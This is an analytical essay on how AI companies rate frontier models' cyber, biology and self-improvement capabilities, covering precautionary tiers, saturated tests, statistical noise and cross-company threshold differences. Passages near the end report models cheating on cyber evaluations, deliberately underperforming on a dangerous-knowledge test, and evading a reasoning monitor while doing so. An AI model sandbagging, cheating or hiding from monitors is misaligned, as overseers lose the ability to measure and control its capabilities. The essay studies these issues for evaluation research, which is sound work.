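| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | 10 broken, at least nine through unknown flaws | "zero-day", and perhaps "many" | Whether the targets are "hardened" or "critical" |
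| Browser trial | Public release broken after 41 hours in all | "zero-day", "hardened", "real-world" | More than one such browser; success without the experts' second request |
| Operating-system trial | Full control within 12 hours | "zero-day", "hardened", "real-world", "without human intervention" | An attack from outside the machine |

The evidence doesn't cover several parts of the definition. Two hardened targets may not count as "many", and Irregular, an outside security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The definition covers exploits "of all severity levels", but OpenAI doesn't break the results down by severity. Browsers and operating systems are critical in the sense that nearly everything depends on them, but OpenAI's description of the danger also mentions military and industrial systems, which its published tests don't include. None of OpenAI's own tests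 had Astra attack a defended organisation from start to finish, so they offer little evidence that it meets the definition the other way, by planning a novel attack from a high-level goal.

The rating still looks reasonable. Major browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software in wide use, so a model that can break one of each within two days can probably break many easier targets. But that is an inference, and OpenAI does not explain how it got from two targets to "many". It also gives no indicative threshold for Critical on any of the cyber tests, so the rating rests on people's judgment that the evidence was enough.

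### When a company cannot rule a tier out

OpenAI had numerical thresholds for biology. At the High tier, it worries mainly that a model could supply the hands-on laboratory skill novices lack, so it gave Astra four tests of laboratory troubleshooting.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Source of the threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | Estimated 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
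| ProtocolQA, open-ended (108 questions) | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | Experts' most common answer to each question | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, and OpenAI concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". OpenAI has not published a rule for how many of the four a model must pass. The thresholds are also based on small groups. For example, the 80th percentile of 12 people is roughly the score of the third or fourth best.

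Astra crossed the tacit-knowledge threshold only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which added the equivalent of 16 correct answers out of 60. OpenAI does this so that safety training can't mask a model's knowledge. The method is designed to err toward overestimating that knowledge, and a model that refused every question would score 100%.

Even if a model genuinely passed the tests, that would not establish that it meets the definition of High. The tests compare the model with experts on written questions, while the definition depends on whether novices can make a weapon with its help. OpenAI acknowledges that further studies in real laboratories might change its conclusion.

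Precautionary classification means placing a model in a tier because the company can't rule that tier out. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 for similar reasons. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Three months later, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while saying that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise describes the company as "treating" three models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

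Assigning a tier as a precaution suited Anthropic's terminology better than OpenAI's. "ASL-3" was by then a label for safeguards alone, so Anthropic could adopt it without claiming anything about what Claude Opus 4 could do. OpenAI's "High" is a label for capability, so when OpenAI uses it as a precaution, the company appears to claim that a model has an ability when it means only that the model may have it.

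OpenAI therefore believes it has shown that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, but it rates the model High in biology only because it has not shown that the model is below that level. Even OpenAI can blur this distinction. In the summary of its findings on Astra, it writes that the model "reaches" the High level in biology, and it calls the rating precautionary only further down. In November it wrote that two newer models "meet" the High threshold, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports the Critical and High ratings for those models in a single sentence, so a reader would naturally assume that they rest on the same kind of finding.

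Suppose a company rates a model High unless it is at least 95% sure that the model is below the threshold. A model with a 6% chance of being above the threshold would get the same label as one with a 99% chance. Counting the High models would therefore overstate how many could help a novice.

A precautionary label also depends on how good the company's tests are. A company with poor tests can rule out very little, so it will put more of its models in the higher tier. If it later improves its tests, it might find that the same models belong in a lower tier.

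There is still a strong case for choosing the higher tier when the evidence is uncertain. Let p be the chance that a model has crossed the threshold, L the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. The safeguards are worth having whenever p × L is greater than C. If L is 100 times C, a chance of just over 1% is enough. When thousands of people could die, a company that waits for proof is making a very bad bet. Proof can also be slow. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its suspicion that Astra was Critical, and a trial that tracks novices in a laboratory could easily take longer.

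Precaution has drawbacks, though. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. It estimated that monitoring its training and evaluation runs adds about 20% to the computing power those runs use. Precaution also weakens the incentive to find out whether a model belongs in the higher tier. Once a model has High safeguards, an expensive laboratory study has little practical value to the company unless it might justify removing them. A year after OpenAI gave GPT-5 a precautionary biology rating, the company's rating for Astra was still precautionary.

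Companies could avoid the ambiguity by including the basis for the tier in its label, such as "High (demonstrated)" or "High (not ruled out)". They would keep the benefits of caution, and readers would know what the label meant.

### How companies replace worn-out tests

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. Because of saturation, OpenAI retired two tests it had used to assess High capability in cybersecurity, CVE-Bench and an internal set of hacking puzzles.

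OpenAI may next retire two of the four biology tests for High, tacit knowledge and TroubleshootingBench. It said in September that it was considering this, although its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from 30 October, still includes TroubleshootingBench. Without those two tests, the same model, Astra, would have passed one test out of two instead of three out of four.

New tests can become too easy almost immediately. For Astra's assessment, OpenAI added SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the problems when given four attempts at each.

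OpenAI also retires tests that have other faults. It dropped two of the three it had used for Critical capability in biology, even though Astra was far below their thresholds. In one, the model had to pick out working proteins from sets of five, and Astra scored zero against an indicative threshold of 30%. OpenAI found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred from the name of a software variable that each set had only one right answer. The other test used an AI model's predictions as the correct answers, so a model could have scored well by reproducing that model's mistakes. OpenAI published Astra's results on both tests one last time and explained the faults. This is good practice, because readers can check that the company didn't drop a test just before a model would have passed it.

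The replacement tests require a model to predict the results of unpublished biological experiments. OpenAI also kept one older test, so there are now four tests for Critical. Astra fell short of the indicative threshold on all four. On the older test it scored 0.528, fairly close to the threshold of 0.600. OpenAI admits that setting thresholds for the three new tests is "difficult". It chose preliminary values after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

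The High thresholds in biology are better supported than the Critical thresholds, because they are based on results from people who took the tests or on answers that experts gave. The Critical thresholds depend on experts' opinions about what score would be worrying, and there is no record of dangerous models to check those opinions against.

All four tests for Critical also concern biological design, so low scores on them can't rule out the tier's other route, in which a model runs the whole production of a threat through laboratory equipment. OpenAI's next assessment began to address this gap. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test, using harmless organisms, of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own.

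When tests change like this, the written definition stays the same, but it doesn't specify a score, so companies need another way to keep the threshold consistent. They can compare models with human experts until models outscore the best of them. They can also run an older model on every new test, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol in cybersecurity. This measures how much better the new model is, but a model could be far better than Sol and still fall short of Critical.

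Trials on real software may remain useful tests the longest. The current release of a browser is hard to saturate because its developers keep fixing the flaws that models find. But each fix changes the test, so results from a trial in 2027 would not be directly comparable with Astra's. Companies probably need both live targets and fixed sets of problems, because fixed sets allow comparisons between models until the models saturate them.

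Readers also need to know which tests count toward a tier. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests used to assess a tier from "additional informational assessments". It lists biology and self-improvement tests "used to assess" a tier, but cybersecurity tests "used to inform the assessment" of one. The looser cybersecurity wording fits how OpenAI classified Astra, with experts making the final judgement.

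### Can a model move down?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026 and rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology. It also rated Astra, but not Sol, High in self-improvement, making Astra its first publicly released model at that level. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting this.

Between GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI's flagship ratings rose or stayed the same in every domain, with Sol going from High to Critical in cybersecurity. One would expect ratings to rise as models improve, but Mowshowitz notes that the models remained High in biology even though GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than before on the High-level tests. That is consistent with a precautionary rating, since a slightly lower score isn't enough evidence to rule the tier out.

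The framework describes no procedure for moving a model down. OpenAI has left open the possibility of lowering Astra's biology rating if laboratory studies find that the model gives novices little help. That would be hard to justify under OpenAI's view that every test result is a lower bound on a model's abilities. A high score can justify a higher tier, but a low score can always mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. To move a model down, OpenAI would have to accept the risk of underestimating it. OpenAI already accepts that risk when it keeps a model out of a tier, as it did when it used low scores to conclude that Astra was not Critical in biology.

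## How easily could a test result put a model in the wrong tier?

OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra below High for AI self-improvement in September 2026, and part of its evidence was a score of 78.05% on a debugging test. The test uses 41 bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports that the score is below its indicative threshold for High, but it doesn't give the threshold in the text of the system card, so readers can't tell how close Astra came to reaching it.

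A little luck can change a model's tier when its true ability is close to the threshold. Similarly, if the pass mark in an exam is 50, a student who usually scores 90 will pass even on a bad day, but a student who usually scores 51 could easily fail. Luck affects a model's score because the model may happen to try the right approach on one run and not on the next, or the company may happen to pick problems that suit the model.

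### How much luck is in a score?

A model that fixes 32 of the 41 bugs scores 78.05%. Suppose Astra had one attempt at each bug, and the 41 bugs are a random sample of those OpenAI could have used. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's true success rate then runs from about 62% to 89%, so this test alone can't establish that the true rate is below the threshold unless the threshold is above 89%. OpenAI may instead have averaged several attempts at each bug. It seems to have done so on a biology test with 108 questions, where Astra's score of 41.36% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers.

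To see how often such a test would misclassify a model, suppose the threshold is 80%, so a model has to fix 33 bugs.

| Model's true success rate | Correct side of the threshold | Chance of landing on the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Below | Under 1% |
| 70% | Below | 9% |
| 75% | Below | 27% |
| 82% | Above | 31% |
| 85% | Above | 15% |
| 90% | Above | 2% |

The test reliably distinguishes a 60% model from a 90% model, but not a 75% model from an 82% model. If a company's models improve in small steps, one will eventually fall in the range where the test is unreliable.

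Astra may have been such a model. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI rated its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, High in self-improvement. The September rating may still have been right, since the successor may be better and OpenAI had other tests besides the 41 bugs. A mistake would have mattered little here, because Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity already required stricter security than a High rating in self-improvement would have.

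The threshold can be wrong as well as the score, especially when it comes from a small group. One of the biology thresholds comes from only 12 scientists. The chance that all 12 people in such a group score below the true 80th percentile of their profession is 7% (0.8 to the power of 12). If that happened, even the group's best score would be too low a threshold.

None of this matters much when a model is far from the threshold. OpenAI ran three tests for Critical capability in biology on both Astra and a version of it that almost never refuses. The second version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third, scoring 0.35 against Astra's 0.40. Both scores were below that test's threshold of 0.60, so the difference didn't affect the result.

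Other evidence can also make up for a very noisy test. METR (2026) estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete software tasks that take humans 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is wide because METR discarded the attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider the estimate robust, but it still concluded that Sol was below Critical in self-improvement, based on other scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. Relying on other evidence was sensible, but it means the test contributed little to the conclusion.

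### Ten attacks on a simulated network

Luck matters even more when a test consists of a few long attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, uses a test called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes its 32 steps, which include exploring the network, stealing passwords, moving between machines and finally extracting data from a protected database. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

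Evaluators have typically made only ten attempts per model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles most of the results below, and OpenAI published UK AISI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
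| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 report | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later test | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7 of 10 | 35–93% |

The result for Anthropic's Mythos Preview doubled between the two tests. A newer version of the model, a better set-up or luck could explain this. If the true rate were 45% both times, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to explain by luck, since a difference of five or more would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

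UK AISI's shorter tests separate those two models less clearly. On expert-level hacking puzzles, Sol scored 95.0% ± 9.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% ± 11.6%, so the ranges overlap. Sol's range extends to 104.8%, which is impossible and suggests that the formula used to calculate the ranges works badly for scores near the maximum.

Evaluators can also read too much into a score of zero. Anterola and colleagues list the success rate of the three models that never finished as below 5%, but 10 or 15 failures are not enough to support that. A model with a true success rate of 5% has only a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts (1 − 0.95^10), and a 92% chance in 50. An evaluator would need to see 72 failures in a row before the 95% interval stayed below 5%. The difference between 0% and 5% matters because an attacker who makes 100 attempts with a 5% model can expect five successes.

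The choice of network may matter more than the number of attempts. UK AISI also tested GPT-5.6 Sol on a 23-step simulation called Doing Life. The model reached step 21 in three of ten attempts but never finished. Doing Life has extra defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, but OpenAI describes the two simulations as similarly difficult overall. If a company assigned tiers by whether a model could complete a simulated attack, Sol's tier would depend on which of the two networks the company picked.

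Success on a simulated network can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a real one. UK AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone directed it to attack. AISI noted that real networks are larger and more complicated than its simulations.

### A trigger of one success

Anterola and colleagues propose using The Last Ones to set a common minimum threshold. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks was "distinguishable from zero" with 100 million tokens. The company would fix the number of attempts and the software around the model in advance. The rate would count as distinguishable from zero if the lower end of an exact confidence interval was above zero, so that the decision wouldn't depend on one noisy result.

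Requiring the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero gives no protection against a single lucky run. The lower end is zero if the model never succeeds and above zero if it succeeds even once, so the rule is equivalent to requiring at least one success. For one success in ten attempts, the interval runs from 0.25% to 45%.

The inference is statistically sound. A model that can't complete the attack will never complete it, so one genuine success proves that the true rate is above zero. But that is a very low bar, and whether a weak model clears it depends mostly on how many attempts it gets. Fixing the number of attempts in advance prevents a company from stopping early when it likes the result so far. However, the proposal leaves that number open, so a company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could choose a small one.

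The success also has to be genuine. Suppose that, because of grading errors or a flaw in the simulation, 1% of attempts by a harmless model count as successes. A test of 50 attempts would then have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false success and triggering the safeguards. Someone should at least read the record of a lone success before the company acts on it.

Requiring stronger evidence of danger would reduce false alarms but let more dangerous models through. If the lower end of the interval had to exceed 5%, a model would need at least three successes in ten attempts to trigger the safeguards. A model that truly succeeds 20% of the time would manage that only about a third of the time. When missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, it makes more sense to apply the safeguards unless the upper end of the interval is below some tolerable rate. This precautionary rule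 also gives companies a reason to test more, because only a long run of failed attempts can bring the upper end down.

Anterola and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no rule partly because it is harder to dispute than a particular number such as 5%. They also argue that OpenAI and UK AISI independently identified a meaningful threshold at the first complete attacks, by GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. But OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, and that model completed none of its ten attempts, so the proposed trigger would have come later than OpenAI's. The proposal is only meant as a minimum, so this doesn't refute it, but it removes one of the reasons for putting the line at the first complete attack.

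### Errors that more attempts can't fix

More attempts reduce the role of luck, but they don't correct a test that consistently overestimates or underestimates models.

Weak elicitation, which means that testers fail to draw out everything a model can do, can put a model in too low a tier. One cause is a small token budget. Anterola and colleagues cite a study of The Last Ones by Folkerts and others, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. (The gain is presumably in steps completed, since the models in that study seem never to have finished the attack.) A model that fails ten times with 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with a billion, and a rich attacker could pay for more tokens than the evaluator used. Giving every model the same budget makes their results comparable, but it doesn't show what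 they could do with more.

How a company combines the results of repeated attempts can matter as much as the budget. The security lab Irregular tested Astra on ten long hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of them (90%) at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. The 90% figure is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying, and the 59% figure to one who has a single chance before the defenders notice. If the threshold were 75%, Astra would exceed it by the first measure but not the second.

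Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol also changed between two of OpenAI's system cards. On FrontierCyber, a test of finding and exploiting flaws in real products, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) according to the July card and 34 of 226 (15%) according to the September card. The model was nominally the same, but the set of challenges had changed, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. A reader who saw only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that.

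Other errors make the tier too high. A model may have seen the problems in training, as OpenAI suspected with ExploitBench, or it may cheat. OpenAI reports that UK AISI observed attempted cheating in 12% of Sol's samples in its cyber tests. If graders miss the cheating, the model looks more capable than it is. But if they count every attempt to cheat as a failure, they may underestimate the model, because it might also have been able to solve the problem properly.

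Faulty test problems can put a model in too high or too low a tier. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks. Faulty problems can also make scores too low. OpenAI retired one of its self-improvement tests after finding that some of the problems were impossible to solve under test conditions.

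Caban argues that the effects of such faults multiply. If a test loses 30% of its validity to bad tasks, 20% to unrealistic simulation and 25% to poor grading, it keeps at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban offers this as a rough model. It probably overstates the risk of a wrong tier, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. For example, a test with some impossible problems and some leaked answers might put a model in the right tier by accident.

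A model might also recognise a test and underperform on purpose, which would lower its tier. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, a drop large enough to move a model across many thresholds. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform covertly.

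These results show that models can underperform deliberately, but not that they tend to. Apollo Research, a safety lab, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly, and the model's accuracy didn't drop. OpenAI reports that in another of Apollo's tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, which would make it hard for the model to know which score to lower. Newer models may be better at working out what a test is for. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra's slightly lower biology scores might reflect deliberate underperformance, though mainly because he is concerned about the problem in general.

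### What margins and repeat tests can repair

A company can allow for luck by acting on scores somewhat below the threshold. In the invented example with 41 bugs and a threshold of 80%, it could apply the safeguards at 29 correct answers or more, instead of 33. A model with a true rate of exactly 80% would then get the safeguards about 95% of the time, up from 56%. But there would also be more false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 70% would trigger the safeguards 54% of the time instead of 9%.

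With a bigger test, the company would need a smaller margin. With 400 problems, it could set the trigger at about 77% and still catch the 80% model 95% of the time, while the 70% model would almost never trigger it. Running the same 41 problems ten times wouldn't achieve this, because it would average out the luck in each run but not the luck in which problems the company chose.

Repeat testing can make a wrong tier more likely if the company picks which result counts. A model with a true rate of 82% has a 31% chance of scoring below the 80% threshold on one set of 41 problems. If the company tests it on three different sets and uses the lowest score, the chance rises to 67%. The company therefore needs to decide beforehand how it will combine the results.

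| Source of error | Usual effect on the tier | Do more runs of the same test help? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in a few attempts | Either way | Yes | A safety margin |
| Luck in the choice of problems | Either way | No | More problems, a safety margin |
| Small token budget or poor tools | Too low | No | Several budgets, a safety margin |
| Problems seen in training | Too high | No | New, unpublished problems |
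| Undetected cheating | Too high | No | Reading the record of each success |
| Impossible problems | Too low | No | Having experts solve them first |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | No | Evidence from the model's ordinary work |

A company can use statistics to calculate the margin it needs for chance variation in test scores, but not the margin it needs for capability its testers failed to draw out. For token budgets, it can at least test at several sizes and extend the trend to what a well-funded attacker could afford. Deliberate underperformance is harder to allow for. A margin of 16 points would have covered the drop that OpenAI produced in Astra, but a model that can lower its score on purpose could lower it further.

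## Do different companies give the same capability the same tier?

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a model that was very good at hacking. OpenAI rated its model, GPT-5.5, High for cybersecurity. Anthropic's model, Claude Mythos Preview, was probably better at hacking, but Anthropic gave it no cybersecurity tier because the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for cybersecurity.

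The clearest difference between the models was in attacks on real software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the model could find zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers with minimal human steering, and in many cases turned them into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published 16 days later, reports that GPT-5.5 worked for days at a time on browsers and other well-defended software. It found promising flaws but never produced a complete attack, largely because it was poor at judging which leads to pursue.

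The gap was smaller on tests that both models took. On UK AISI's simulated corporate network, Mythos Preview succeeded slightly more often than GPT-5.5, but the difference could be due to chance. This is true whether GPT-5.5 completed two attacks, as Anterola and colleagues list, or only one, as OpenAI reports. On UK AISI's shorter expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than any other model, but its lead was within the margin of error.

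OpenAI would almost certainly have rated Mythos Preview at least High, since a model can qualify by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI would have rated it Critical. The model had some steering, even if "minimal", and an outside tester found that it couldn't discover any new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (an isolated environment for running software).

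### A missing label with strict safeguards

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview far more than OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5. It offered the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Automated monitors tracked three kinds of use: those that are almost never legitimate, such as writing computer worms; legitimate but riskier work, such as developing exploits; and ordinary searches for vulnerabilities. Anthropic didn't block any of these, because it wanted its partners to use the model for defence. For general releases, it planned to block the first kind and much of the second.

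Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic also spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. It had never done this for an earlier model.

OpenAI, meanwhile, released GPT-5.5 to the public with stronger cyber safeguards than before. The public could use the model rated High but not the one without a rating, which is the opposite of what someone would expect if they took the labels as a guide to access.

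Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview, though it noted that its policy hadn't required this. Someone who had read the policy beforehand couldn't have predicted the decision. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised in advance that any model rated High would have safeguards before release. A tier is useful partly because it makes a company's behaviour predictable, even if a company without one sometimes behaves more cautiously.

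Anthropic covers cyberattacks in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's law. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that this framework sorts cyber risks into tiers and considers how novel, persistent and automated the attacks are. But Anthropic didn't place Mythos Preview in any of those tiers in the cybersecurity chapter of the model's system card.

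### Why did three companies disagree about biology?

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI treated Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 as above their lower thresholds for biological weapons as a precaution. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro, released later that year, as below its own threshold.

Weaker biology knowledge in Gemini 3 Pro seems unlikely to be the main reason, since it was the newest of the three models and the leading companies' models tend to perform similarly in this domain. When SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with other leading models in April 2026, GPT-5.5 was at or near the top on tests of knowledge but no better than models already available on longer practical tasks.

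Two newer models scored similarly on SecureBio's virology test, which involves troubleshooting laboratory experiments, partly from images. Human experts average 22.1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1.

The two-point gap means little, because a company can shift its scores by more than that when it changes how it runs the test. After Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

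The disagreement more plausibly comes from differences in definition. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold also depended on expected harm, so an assessor could believe that Gemini 3 Pro would help someone with basic training and still place it below the threshold if they thought few people would try.

The burden of proof may have mattered as much. Suppose all three companies believed their model had a 30% chance of being above the threshold. A company that uses the higher tier unless it can rule it out would place its model above the threshold, while a company that waits for evidence that its model has reached the threshold would place it below. Google DeepMind could show how much this mattered by publishing whether it could have ruled out that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the threshold, as well as whether it thought the model had.

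Even companies that use the same test can set different thresholds. Anthropic considers a virology score notable if it matches the experts' average of 22.1%, while OpenAI set Astra's indicative threshold at 31%. A model that scored 25% would count as notable at Anthropic but fall below OpenAI's threshold. Today's best models score so far above both thresholds that the difference no longer affects their tiers.

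Anthropic now puts less effort into deciding whether a model has crossed the lower threshold. It may spend less time on this question when the safeguards that a threshold calls for are already in place. In the summary of its September card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has the capability, but in the main text it finds this difficult to say with full confidence and treats the model as having the capability to be conservative. Spending less effort on the question is a sensible use of researchers' time, but it makes Anthropic's classifications less useful for comparing models.

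### What "Critical" means at different companies

Jackson and colleagues collected the cybersecurity thresholds that companies had published by January 2026. Several companies use the label "Critical", but they mean very different things by it.

| Company and label | Who the attacker is | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Critical | Someone moderately skilled, for example with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | Finding new, valuable flaws and automating attacks on them |
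| Microsoft, High | Someone with low to medium skill | Highly disruptive attacks, for example through new zero-day exploits |
| Microsoft, Critical | Someone with low skill, or a well-resourced expert | For the unskilled, exploiting major flaws. For the expert, new strategies against hardened targets |
| Magic, Critical | An expert, or a talented computer science student | For the expert, finding zero-day flaws at a tenth of the cost or less. For the student, a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure in three months with $1 million of computing |
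| OpenAI, High | Not specified | Automated attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automated discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical | Anyone who can give the model a goal | Autonomous zero-day attacks on many hardened systems, or new attack strategies carried out from start to finish |

Amazon's Critical tier is much closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical. To reach Amazon's Critical, a model only has to materially help a moderately skilled person, whereas to reach OpenAI's Critical it has to work without human intervention. Amazon's Critical and OpenAI's High also both require safeguards before release.

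The security lab Irregular tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and found that it gave significant help to novices and moderately skilled attackers in finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI rated the model High. An assessor using Amazon's definition could reasonably have rated it Critical, provided that the flaws were new and valuable and that public tools didn't already offer the same help. If Amazon had built the same model and rated it Critical, a customer who compared only the labels would conclude that it was more dangerous than OpenAI's.

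Google DeepMind's terminology can cause a different confusion because it calls all its thresholds "critical capability levels", while OpenAI uses "Critical" for its top tier. Jackson and colleagues list Google's cyber threshold under "Critical" in their table, even though Anterola and colleagues think it describes roughly the same harm as OpenAI's High.

### Which thresholds correspond?

Matching companies' tiers by what a model can do works better than matching them by label. The matches in the following table are approximate, and the Google DeepMind column refers to its September 2025 framework.

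| What the model can do | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known biological weapons | High | Lower weapons threshold | Critical capability level, if the added harm would be severe |
| Help experts develop new biological weapons | Critical | Higher weapons threshold | No separate level |
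| Automate attacks on reasonably defended computer systems | High | No equivalent | Critical capability level, if the added harm would be severe |
| Attack many hardened computer systems on its own | Critical | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Do the work of a good mid-career research engineer | High | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Greatly accelerate AI progress | Critical | Automated research threshold | Critical capability level |

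Companies can classify the same model differently even when their tiers closely match. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High tier in cybersecurity without reaching Google DeepMind's comparable level, because OpenAI considers what the model can do and Google DeepMind considers how much harm would follow.

Other thresholds have no counterpart. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tier like Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic considers applicable to Mythos 5.1 and some earlier models. Meta's 2025 cyber thresholds include automated scams, in which a model might spend weeks gaining a victim's trust, while OpenAI's cyber tiers are about breaking into computer systems.

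Anthropic has a "Tier 2" threshold for manipulation, whereas OpenAI has set no levels for it. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the Tier 2 range on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the people being influenced were simulated.

### The models of autumn 2026

On 1 September 2026, the day OpenAI confirmed Astra as Critical, Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic considers them the strongest it has released in cybersecurity. The card's summary gives no cyber tier, so readers can't tell from the labels how the model's capability compares with Astra's. Both companies ran ExploitBench, but Astra got a perfect score, so the result doesn't show the limit of its ability.

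The two companies' restrictions were much more alike than their labels. They seem to have reached similar conclusions about who should have access, though only one of them used a tier to decide. Fable 5.1, the public version, blocks many cyber tasks that attackers could misuse, but it will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user. Anthropic planned to relax the cyber safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it had vetted. OpenAI planned to extend access to Astra's most advanced cyber functions from an initial group of testers to more defenders, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

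In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree. Both treat their models as above the lower threshold and below the higher one, but they used different evidence for the higher threshold. OpenAI relied mainly on Astra's scores on four tests of biological prediction and design. Anthropic put more weight on people's experience with Mythos 5.1. None of its expert testers rated the model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's, and testers found that it rarely had original ideas and made mistakes only experts would catch.

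Anthropic still applied broader biological safeguards to Mythos 5.1 than the lower threshold requires, restricting help with some legitimate research that could also be dangerous. Its policy calls for similar protections once a model crosses the higher threshold. Two companies can therefore assign the same tier but differ in how strict their safeguards are.

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to disagree about AI research capability. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 didn't cross its threshold for automated research, while OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement in November. Much of the difference comes from how the companies define their tiers. A model could easily match a good mid-career research engineer, as OpenAI's High tier requires, without doubling the pace of AI progress or being able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff.

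But definitions may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as well below the capability of its human researchers and engineers, so it might not have met OpenAI's High threshold either. OpenAI's model was also more than two months newer. The simplest way to check would be for Anthropic to assess its model against OpenAI's wording.

### Should companies share their thresholds?

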